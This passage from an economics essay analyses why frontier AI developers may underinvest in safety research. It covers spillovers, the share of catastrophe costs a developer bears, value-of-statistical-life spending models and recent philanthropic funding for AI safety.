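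The clients would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more safety work, but they don't do this when each bargains separately. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. The provider can refuse access to any client that does not pay, but it still doesn't get the full value of its safety work because it must bargain over the price.

The provider can also invest too much. If it does so much safety training that clients stop doing their own, each client pays partly to avoid falling behind the others. When competition is fierce and the provider has strong bargaining power, these payments can raise its investment above the level that maximizes industry profit. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may underinvest.

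The model covers only low-impact errors, which become predictably less frequent as training data grows, and not catastrophes. Its main version has a single provider, so no rival developers can copy the safety training. The model adds a reason for underinvestment besides spillovers, and this reason would remain even if every finding stayed secret.

### When a developer wants rivals to copy it

A developer whose own staff, investors and business would suffer in a catastrophe has reason to care how safe its rivals' systems are. Value that reaches rivals, counted so far as a loss of incentive, can therefore be a reason to fund safety research. Arrow thought that basic research would pay its funder only if others could not use it, but a method that prevents catastrophes can benefit its funder more when others use it too.

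In the earlier example, a method cuts each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe from 10% to 1%. With three developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 27% to 3% if all of them use the method, but only to 20% if the discoverer keeps it to itself. The discoverer gets more than twice as much protection from its rivals' adoption as from its own.

Publishing is worthwhile for the discoverer when

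$$a \times \Delta p \times L > K$$

where $a$ is the chance that rivals adopt the method because of publication, $\Delta p$ is how much their adoption lowers the chance of catastrophe, $L$ is what the discoverer itself would lose in one, and $K$ is the commercial advantage that it gives up. The table assumes that the discoverer would lose $1 billion and that both rivals adopt the method or neither does.

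| Each developer's risk without the method | Risk with it | Chance that rivals adopt it | Value of publishing to the discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 100% | $168 million |
| 10% | 1% | 20% | $34 million |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 100% | $1.8 million |

If secrecy brings a commercial advantage worth $50 million, the discoverer should publish only in the top row. The spillover can then also decide whether the research happens at all. The method is worth $123 million if kept secret ($73 million in protection plus the $50 million advantage), compared with $241 million in protection if it is published and adopted. A project costing $150 million would therefore be worth funding only if the developer expected its rivals to use the result.

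This weakens the claim that spillovers always discourage safety research, but it does not remove the shortfall. Each developer can still free ride by waiting for another to make the discovery. And $L$ includes only the discoverer's own loss, which may be a tiny part of what everyone would lose.

Developers have the most reason to keep a safety method secret when it also makes models more useful, because publishing it helps competitors win customers and may speed up the development of dangerous systems. A developer loses little by sharing a test for dangerous abilities if customers do not pay for the test. Secrecy sometimes also improves safety. If a company publishes exactly how it detects criminals who misuse its model, they can learn to avoid detection. Sharing the details privately with rivals could help prevent the same misuse elsewhere without informing the criminals, if the rivals keep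 the secret.

Companies that depend on one another's safety may also agree to hide their failures. Trout describes how American nuclear companies saw themselves as "hostages of each other" after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because another accident anywhere could ruin them all. They built an unusually effective system of self-regulation, with federal regulators as a check. But when the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out, other plant owners pressed them to settle. The settlement spared the industry further bad publicity and kept the rest of the evidence out of court, where other operators and the public might have learned from it.

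## How much of a catastrophe's cost a developer counts as its own

The third premise of the underprovision argument is that a developer captures only a small share of what its safety research is worth. When the research prevents a catastrophe, how much the developer captures depends mainly on θ (theta), the internalized share, which is the fraction of the social cost that the developer counts as its own. A developer with a θ of 1% would count a $1 trillion disaster as a $10 billion loss, while one with a θ of 100% would count the full $1 trillion.

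### The judgment-proof company

A driver with $1,000 in savings and no insurance has no more to lose from a $10 million lawsuit than from a $1,000 one. Lawyers call such a driver *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay the full damages, so that the threat of liability deters too little. Large companies are judgment-proof too when the harm is large enough. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out, the law cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid harm beyond what the company is worth. If $V$ is the most that its owners can lose and $H$ is the harm, then

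$$\theta \le \frac{V}{H} \quad \text{when } H > V$$

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from the AI policy writer Dean Ball, in which someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. Anthropic can't lose more than its own value, so θ, the share of the damage it counts as its own cost, is at most 16%. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society but at most $80 million to Anthropic.

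Baker uses half of the $800 billion, because he reckons a company would already be bankrupt if it had to pay out half its market value. That may be a fair guess about how much the victims could collect. But the shareholders of a bankrupt company usually lose everything, so their incentive depends on the full $800 billion.

Anthropic is now worth about twice as much. It listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and its market value at the close on December 3 was $1.62 trillion, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026). At that value, the limit on θ for the same cyberattack rises to 32%.

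| Harm | θ at most, company worth $800 billion | θ at most, company worth $1.62 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 80% | 100% |
| $5 trillion | 16% | 32% |
| $20 trillion | 4% | 8% |
| $100 trillion | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Once the harm exceeds the company's value, a harm ten times as large reduces θ to a tenth. The limit on θ also moves with the company's share price. CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* reports that Anthropic's shares fell to around $73 within days of the listing, which briefly took its value below $1 trillion. The limit for a $5 trillion harm was then just under 20%, and it rose to 32% within weeks, although the change in share price did not affect how bad a catastrophe would be for the public.

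Trout cites studies of environmental damage as strong evidence that companies take less care when they could not pay for an accident. But he adds that precautions are in effect cheaper for such a company, because money it spends on them is money its victims can't collect if it goes bankrupt. This matters little when the accident is very unlikely, because the company will probably never face the claim.

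### The $20 billion test

Trout doubts that judgment-proofness is the main problem in AI. In December 2025 he asked whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages, which he took to be the most that insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. It was less clear that the start-ups could. Much of their value lay in algorithms, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and in staff, who are free to leave. Trout thought that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money, if the disaster did not scare off their investors.

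Trout's figures for Anthropic are far out of date. He put its value at about $60 billion and its revenue at about $2 billion a year. By the end of October 2026 its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and the listing and a private share sale together raised $107 billion. A $20 billion judgment would have cost a third of the company's value on Trout's figures, but would cost little more than 1% of the $1.5 trillion valuation. OpenAI has also grown. Trout put its 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion, while press reports cited in *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), an article on a German investor site, put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone at about $10 billion. Trout's doubts may still apply to smaller start-ups such as Cohere and Mistral.

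Trout had previously argued that judgment-proofness was the industry's main distortion, and his new conclusion surprised him. He expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would run their companies much the same way even if the law required OpenAI and xAI to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He infers that something other than limited assets drives their decisions.

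The thought experiment is persuasive within its range, but the test stops at $20 billion because Trout wanted to know what insurers could correct. We can infer little from a pass about a $5 trillion catastrophe, for which Anthropic could pay less than a third of the damage even if it sold everything at its current market value.

### Lost profits and the survival motive

The basic model of judgment-proofness counts only the assets a company has today. Trout summarizes 2017 work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who pointed out that the owners of an insolvent company also lose its future profits, whether it shuts down or its creditors take it over.

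Suppose a company has $100 billion in assets after debts, and investors value its future profits at another $700 billion. Its θ for a $5 trillion harm would be 2% with only the assets counted, and 16% with the future profits included. The figures in the table already include expected future profits because they use market value, so adding those profits again would count them twice.

The survival motive can push θ above 100%. If the same company faced a $200 billion judgment and could not raise the money, its owners would lose $800 billion, four times the harm. They would then have reason to take more care than the harm justifies. Investors would probably rescue a company with such good prospects, though, and the owners would then lose only about $200 billion.

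However, a company can also fail by running out of money. Evans and Gilpatric found that when this is the greater danger, companies take less care than even the basic judgment-proof model predicts, because each dollar spent on precautions brings bankruptcy closer. They had pollution in mind, where precautions are purely a cost, whereas a safer chatbot may sell better. Trout cites research in which companies with thin margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. He thinks the leaders of many AI start-ups fear falling behind competitors more than they fear a rare disaster.

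The survival motive could move θ in either direction, and Anthropic's accounts give some support to both possibilities. The company made $1.6 billion in adjusted operating income in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Yet *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* reports a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter and about $895 billion of commitments to buy computing capacity. Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*, citing the company's filing, notes that Anthropic must make many of these payments even if demand falls short. So a company that could easily pay a $20 billion judgment may still have reason to put next year's revenue ahead of preventing a rare catastrophe.

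### Government rescue

Owners have less to fear from a disaster if they expect the government to save their company afterward. Economists call this *charity hazard*. Trout says it arises only when the disaster is large enough to force the government to act and the government thinks it can't do without the industry. He thinks AI disasters could be large enough, and observes that American administrations of both parties increasingly treat the AI industry as critical to the economy and national security.

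If Anthropic's owners saw a 40% chance that a rescue would save half their stake, their expected loss would fall by a fifth, and θ for the $5 trillion harm would fall from 32% to 26%. Government relief for the victims, by contrast, lowers θ only if it covers a bill that the company could otherwise have paid, and after a $5 trillion disaster the owners would have nothing left to pay with.

Trout is unsure how much the expectation of a rescue lowers θ. His brief look at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggested that the companies responsible received little charity, though they relied on the government's emergency services. A disaster may also bring harsh new regulation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, and the more an industry expects that, the less it can count on a rescue. The effect on θ may therefore be small.

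### Harms that courts cannot trace

A company has less to fear from a harm that nobody can connect to it. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's model. Some courts also refuse to hold a company liable when someone else misuses its product, as has happened with gun manufacturers. Judges sometimes limit liability simply because the total would be enormous.

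Under current American law, victims would probably also have to show that the developer was careless. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable (responsible regardless of how careful they were) if the courts see AI as socially useful. Carelessness is hard to prove while nobody agrees on what precautions are reasonable. But another law professor, Anat Lior, noted in the same article that courts can assign blame without understanding how an AI system works internally, and a self-driving car running a red light, for example, may be enough proof.

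Sharing the blame with other companies and users may make little difference when the harm is very large. If Anthropic bore half the blame for a $5 trillion disaster, its $2.5 trillion share would still bankrupt it and leave its θ at 32%. With a tenth of the blame, its share would be $500 billion, which its owners could lose without being wiped out, and θ would fall to 10%.

Untraceable harm matters most when the developer escapes blame altogether. If that happened in half of all such disasters, θ, the share of the cost the developer counts as its own, would halve. A spectacular catastrophe is probably easier to trace than a stolen password, and investors may abandon a company long before a court reaches a verdict. But after the worst disasters, courts might not be functioning at all.

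### Neglect of rare events

A developer might accept full responsibility for a disaster and still do too little to prevent it, because it underestimates the risk. If a company would bear 32% of the cost but believes the risk is half its true size, it behaves as though it would bear 16%.

According to Trout, people tend either to treat very small probabilities as zero or to exaggerate them greatly, and they give too little weight to events they cannot easily picture. Managers often hold their posts for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter, so a disaster expected once in fifty years is likely to be left to a successor. Technology founders are known for their optimism. Trout adds a version of the *winner's curse*, in which the winning bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, the developer most willing to build powerful systems quickly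 is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

Neglect of rare events probably lowers θ, but this is less certain for frontier developers than for most companies, because their leaders often talk about catastrophe. Trout cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2023 put the chance of a disaster on the scale of human civilization at 10–25%. Anthropic's filing for its listing also warned investors of catastrophic and existential risks. Still, people can state a probability in an interview without using it when they set a budget, and nothing in the public record shows which number a developer uses.

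### Racing and the rival who would do it anyway

Trout thinks that racing for market share distorts safety decisions at least as much as limited assets do. He estimates that OpenAI spent about 150% of its revenue on research and development in 2024. Such a race raises research spending, but the money goes to whatever brings an advantage soonest, which is rarely preventing catastrophes. As evidence, he cites reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release. He also mentions that OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems.

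These are anecdotes, and some suggest the opposite. Amodei said in late 2026 that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to an automated stock alert, MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*. But Anthropic has warned investors about the pressure. According to *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), its prospectus lists the risks that competitors could gain an edge by developing models faster and that AI could advance faster than Anthropic can put safety measures in place.

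Racing also gives developers a reason to discount their own responsibility, since a rival might cause the same catastrophe anyway. Suppose two developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so that the chance of at least one is 19%. If one of them becomes perfectly safe, the total falls to 10%, a gain of 9 percentage points instead of 10, because there was a 1% chance that both would have caused a catastrophe. This small discount is correct, and it reduces the precaution's value to society just as much as its value to the developer, so θ stays the same.

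Suppose the developer believes there is an 80% chance that its rival will cause a catastrophe if it doesn't. It then values its own safety at 2 percentage points instead of 9, and its θ falls to less than a quarter of its earlier value. This belief is tempting because it gives the developer an excuse for doing less about safety.

A developer is sometimes right to believe that its rival would cause the catastrophe anyway. If both use the same flawed design, and whichever finishes first will cause the catastrophe, one developer's caution achieves very little. Both would be safer if both stopped, but they have no agreement to do so. Even a developer that counted the catastrophe's full cost as its own (θ = 100%) would face this problem.

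The belief does not weaken a developer's reason to share its safety methods with rivals. Racing therefore discourages a developer from slowing down or restricting its own models more than from doing research it is willing to share.

### The argument that developers would die too

Extinction needs separate treatment because no lawsuit or bankruptcy would follow it. In an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the law professor Gabriel Weil says that developers would feel their own deaths as a loss, but a smaller one than the deaths of eight billion people and the loss of all future civilization. He is responding to the argument that developers already have all the incentive they need, since they and their families would die too.

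Defenders of the argument could reply that this comparison is beside the point. A selfish person doesn't need to feel everyone's loss to avoid an action that would kill them. What matters is how they weigh their own death against what they stand to gain. Suppose that releasing a model would bring the world a benefit $G$ and add a probability $p$ of extinction, which would cost the world $H$. The person deciding receives a share $g$ of the benefit and bears a share $h$ of the harm. Society should want the release when $pH < G$, but a selfish decision-maker wants it when $phH < gG$. The highest acceptable risks are therefore

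$$p_{\text{society}} = \frac{G}{H}, \qquad p_{\text{selfish}} = \frac{g}{h} \times \frac{G}{H}$$

The two are equal when $g = h$. Someone who received one eight-billionth of the benefit and bore one eight-billionth of the harm would make the right choice for everybody out of self-interest alone. Someone whose share of the benefit is larger than their share of the harm will accept too much risk.

The people who run AI companies could be willing to accept far more risk than society should. If a release is worth $1 trillion to the world, or $125 for each of eight billion people, and each person values their survival at $10 million, the figure Filan gives for American regulators, society should accept a risk of at most 1 in 80,000. An executive who would gain $1 billion from the release, and who values their own life at $100 billion, ten thousand times the ordinary figure, would still accept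 a risk of 1 in 100. That is 800 times society's limit.

This example understates how much of the loss a selfish executive would ignore, because it leaves out future generations. It may also overstate the risk the executive would accept, since another billion dollars may mean little to someone who is already very rich. But power, fame and the chance to shape history may matter more to such people, and a successful developer's leaders would receive a large share of those too.

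Fear of death is also a weaker reason for caution in a race. An executive who expects a rival to destroy the world anyway expects to die whatever they decide, so caution won't save them. An executive who refuses a profitable release for the sake of everyone else has a higher θ because they care about other people, and the argument from fear of death was supposed to work without that concern.

At Anthropic, the seven co-founders decide how much of a catastrophe's cost the company counts as its own. Goel reports that they kept just over half the votes after the company's listing. According to WGCU, they also sold more than 23 million shares in the listing, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. They can keep that money even if a later catastrophe ruins the company.

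### A range for θ

Anyone can calculate the limit on θ from a company's market value and an assumed harm. The corrections are much harder to measure, because they depend on what a few people believe about courts, rescues, risks and rivals. Nobody can infer θ from safety budgets either. A developer may spend on safety to protect its reputation or keep its staff, and how much it spends also depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and how much it expects research to help.

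The table gives three sets of assumptions for a $5 trillion harm and a company worth $1.62 trillion. The first row comes from data, and the others are guesses. Multiplying the corrections assumes that they are independent.

| | High case | Middle case | Low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the owners can lose, as a share of the harm | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Chance that the disaster is traced to the company and ruins it | 90% | 50% | 25% |
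| Part of the loss that remains after expected rescue | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Risk as the company sees it, relative to the true risk | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Part that remains after an exaggerated belief that a rival would do it anyway | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| **θ** | **29%** | **4%** | **0.2%** |

For a $50 trillion harm, every result would be a tenth as large. For harms well below the company's value, θ could be close to 100% if courts can trace them to the company and it takes the risk seriously. So the third premise looks right for the largest catastrophes and doubtful for accidents costing tens of billions.

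Investors who own shares in many companies could make θ higher than the table suggests. They would lose money on all of those shares in a $5 trillion disaster, so they have reason to want more caution than someone who owns only Anthropic. Anthropic will have more of these investors once it joins the Nasdaq-100, an index that many funds track, in December 2026, but they can't outvote the founders.

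A low θ does not reduce spending in the same proportion, because the first precautions are usually the most effective. Baker models this with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster, where roughly every $6 million spent on safety halves the remaining risk. The right amount to spend is then $35 million. A company with a θ of 8% would spend $13 million, more than a third of that. On the same assumptions, a company would spend about 70% of the right amount in the table's high case and just under a fifth in the middle case. In the low case it would spend nothing, because its first dollar would save it only about nine cents, although that dollar would save society $57.

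## What averting an AI catastrophe is worth, and what is spent

How much worthwhile research a low θ leaves unfunded depends on the total cost of a catastrophe, how far research can reduce the risk, and how much funding it already receives. Governments have a standard method for valuing the lives at stake, because they often have to decide what a safer road or cleaner air is worth.

### The value of a statistical life

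Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the *value of a statistical life*. It adds up many people's *willingness to pay*, the most they would give up to obtain a benefit, for small reductions in risk. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the guide by the US Environmental Protection Agency that gives this example, stresses that the figure is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Samuelson's condition for a public good also adds up individuals' willingness to pay.

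American agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from wages, according to Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* People who service nuclear reactors or fly new planes earn extra for the danger, and the size of this premium shows how much money they want for taking the risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

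In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the lives that new limits on fine particles and ozone would save, because it considered its past estimates too uncertain (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). Estimates of deaths from AI rest on far less data than estimates of deaths from air pollution.

At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per person. If all 330 million Americans share the risk, avoiding it is worth $33 trillion. Agencies normally use this method for much smaller risks, and someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk may not have $100,000 to avoid one a thousand times as large. But a 1% risk spread over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is at the top of the range that EPA rules deal with.

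### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses this value to work out how much a country should spend to lower the risk of extinction from AI. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP. He claims only that people will accept large costs to avoid a risk of that size, not that 4% was the right amount.

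In the model, a typical person has income $y$, spends $x$ of it on lowering the risk, and consumes the rest, $c = y - x$. With probability $\delta(x)$ everyone dies at the end of the period. The person chooses $x$ to maximize

$$u(c) + (1 - \delta(x))\,\beta V$$

where $u(c)$ is the satisfaction from consuming now, $V$ is the value of the rest of the person's life, and $\beta$ discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it brings in better odds of survival:

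$$u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V$$

Multiplying both sides by $x$ and dividing by $u'(c)\,c$ gives a formula for $s$, the share of income to spend:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \underbrace{\frac{-\delta'(x)\,x}{\delta(x)}}_{\text{effectiveness}} \times \underbrace{\delta(x)}_{\text{risk}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}}_{\text{value of life}}$$

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value, so that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. For the value of life he divides $10 million by American consumption of $56,000 a person, which gives about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1%, the estimate is

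$$\frac{s}{1-s} = 0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%$$

The model assumes everybody spends the same amount at once, so the formula shows how much a country would choose to spend if it had already solved its free-rider problem.

The quick estimate treats effectiveness as fixed, although it changes with the amount spent. Jones's full version uses

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

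Here $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, $\varphi$ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, the catastrophe would strike after ten years, and half of the risk is removable. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

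| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of a statistical life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Value of a statistical life of $15 million | 20.2% |
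| The risk strikes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective spending can raise or lower the optimal budget. Each dollar removes more risk, but that leaves less risk for later dollars to remove, which is why the optimum is lower at 80% than in the baseline.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn evenly from ranges, such as a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, so fewer than 2% of the runs fell in between. When he raised the upper limit on the risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges that Jones chose, so they don't mean that there is a one-in-three chance that spending on AI risk is pointless.

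### When the right amount is zero

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. In Jones's approximation this happens when

$$\xi\,T \times \text{WTP} < 1$$

where $\xi$ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, $T$ is the number of years of spending, and WTP is what a person would pay to get rid of all the removable risk, measured in years of income.

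A typical 40-year-old will have about 30 years left to live when the risk strikes in ten years, so Jones lowers the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption. Half of the 1% risk can be removed, so willingness to pay is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 60% of a year's income. The first dollar spent then brings about 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = $3 of benefit. That benefit would fall to $0.60 if spending were only a fifth as effective, or to $0.30 if the risk were 0.1%, and in either case the best budget is zero.

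Jones doesn't consider a developer that counts only part of the benefit, but his formula is easy to extend to that case. If the developer counts a share θ of the benefit, its return on the first dollar is 3θ, so it spends nothing unless θ is above one third. (Without Jones's approximation, the return is about 4.2θ and the cutoff is just under a quarter.) For extinction, θ would be far below either cutoff if the developer's owners counted only their money. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, and the owners of a company worth $1.62 trillion could lose at most 0.05% of that.

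The cutoff depends heavily on how much loss the first dollar prevents. In Baker's example of a $5 trillion cyberattack, the first dollar saves society $57, so a company would start spending at a θ of about 2%. Baker assumes that a few million dollars would halve the risk, while Jones assumes that removing a quarter of it would take a year's GDP. A company with a low θ spends too little under Baker's assumption and nothing under Jones's.

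### A case that does not rest on future generations

Many arguments for preventing extinction appeal to the vast number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think a government that followed this reasoning would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept this. They argue that the American government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even by the ordinary rules it applies to roads and pollution.

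They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population below 9 billion. They assume that Americans run the same risk as everyone else.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade | 0.1 percentage points |
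| Cut in each American's risk of death (five-ninths of that) | 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved, out of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of that value for Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion |

The package's benefits exceed its cost even when the analysis excludes everyone outside the United States and everyone born after 2025. Most of the inputs are deliberately low. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

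However, AI accounts for very little of the package. Of the about $320 billion in costs they itemize, roughly $300 billion is for pandemics and up to $10 billion, or $1 billion a year, is for AI safety and governance. The package could pass the test even if its AI research achieved nothing, because it mostly pays for vaccines, protective equipment and disease surveillance.

If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion is worth spending on AI alone if it lowers the risk over the decade by 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, and research could plausibly achieve it, but Shulman and Thornley make no separate estimate for AI. Their calculation also doesn't justify spending more than the $1 billion a year they propose.

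### Guesses about the risk

No AI system has caused a catastrophe of this kind, so nobody can estimate the risk from past frequencies. Shulman and Thornley rely on the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over a century. He multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance that it would lead to such a catastrophe. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative they use, and mention that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly when the wording changed slightly.

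Jones allows for this by using a risk of 1%, well below the survey's answers. But with his other baseline values, the approximation gives a budget of zero for any risk below a third of 1%. Someone who put the risk over the next decade at 0.1% could accept the rest of the model and still reject any spending. Jones said in an interview with Gilson (2026) that the risk justifies action because it is "there and not zero", which is a stronger claim than his model supports.

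### Guesses about what spending achieves

It is even harder to know how much a dollar lowers the risk. Shulman and Thornley judge it plausible that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of the possible worlds consistent with what we know about our own. Jones assumes a value for effectiveness and tries others.

In Jones's baseline, spending $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, given annual American GDP of about $31 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the same money would lower it by 0.1 points, more than 20 times as much. The gap may be partly because their package covers three kinds of risk, some of which may be cheaper to reduce.

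Jones's percentages seem too high for the effectiveness he assumes. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 every year for ten years would cost each person about $88,000. It would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000, less than half the cost.

The most likely reason is that the model counts ten years of the spending's effect on the risk but seems to count only one year of lost consumption. If the cost covers all ten years too, the first dollar brings about 30 cents of benefit instead of $3, and the best budget in the baseline case is zero. The cutoff of one third for θ also disappears, because even a party that counted the full cost of a catastrophe would spend nothing.

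Heavy spending could still be right, but only if the risk were higher or the measures more effective. With a risk of 5%, the first dollar would return about $1.50. If spending were ten times as effective as Jones assumes, the best budget for a 1% risk would be around 2% of GDP a year. His claim that at least 1% of GDP is usually worth spending may therefore be true, but it depends on an untested guess about effectiveness. The estimate of willingness to pay is better supported, because it comes from choices people make about other risks.

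Jones's formula also assumes that the hundredth billion dollars is almost exactly as productive as the first. That may be reasonable for economy-wide measures, but a young research field with few experts could run out of good projects much sooner.

### Mitigation is broader than research

In Jones's model, $x$ covers anything that lowers the risk. The 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic was mostly lost business, not spending on science. In slides from August 2025, Jones lists safety research, slowing AI development, and concentrating on narrow uses such as medical research as possible measures. A country could therefore spend 1% of GDP on mitigation by giving up some of the income that AI would have brought, without funding any additional research.

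Slowing down could also lead to more deaths. The same slides summarize Jones's earlier work on how much risk people should accept for AI's benefits. If AI brought only faster economic growth, fairly cautious people would accept an extinction risk of 2% at most. If it also halved death rates from disease, they might accept 25%, since it makes little difference to them whether they die from cancer or from AI. Safety research that causes no delay avoids this trade-off, which is a reason to fund it before more drastic measures. But no published estimate separates research from everything else in Jones's total.

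### What grantmakers spend

Philanthropy has the clearest public record of any part of safety spending. The largest grantmaker by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

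The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, gives best guesses for eleven funders. The five largest are as follows.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | For 2025, public grants from two of its funds, a wider category than its own $351 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Mostly gifts by donors it advises; the 2026 figure doubles the first half of the year |
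| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | An estimate for its whole AI resilience programme |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Also includes AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly work on extinction risk from AI, including efforts to restrict AI |

The funders in the bulletin together gave about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals include some money twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds an organization that makes its own grants.

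The total for 2026 probably overstates what grantees will spend on safety research that year. Coefficient Giving's commitments include more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress instead of making it safer. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalizing more than $130 million in grants when Zaremba, the head of the programme, described them in *Resilience in the age of AI*. Those grants cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models, and Zaremba doesn't say how much goes to each.

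Even so, spending has grown rapidly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. If grantmakers reach $1.8 billion in 2026, they alone will have spent at least 36 times that amount, and more than the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley wanted the American government to spend on AI.

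### What governments and developers add

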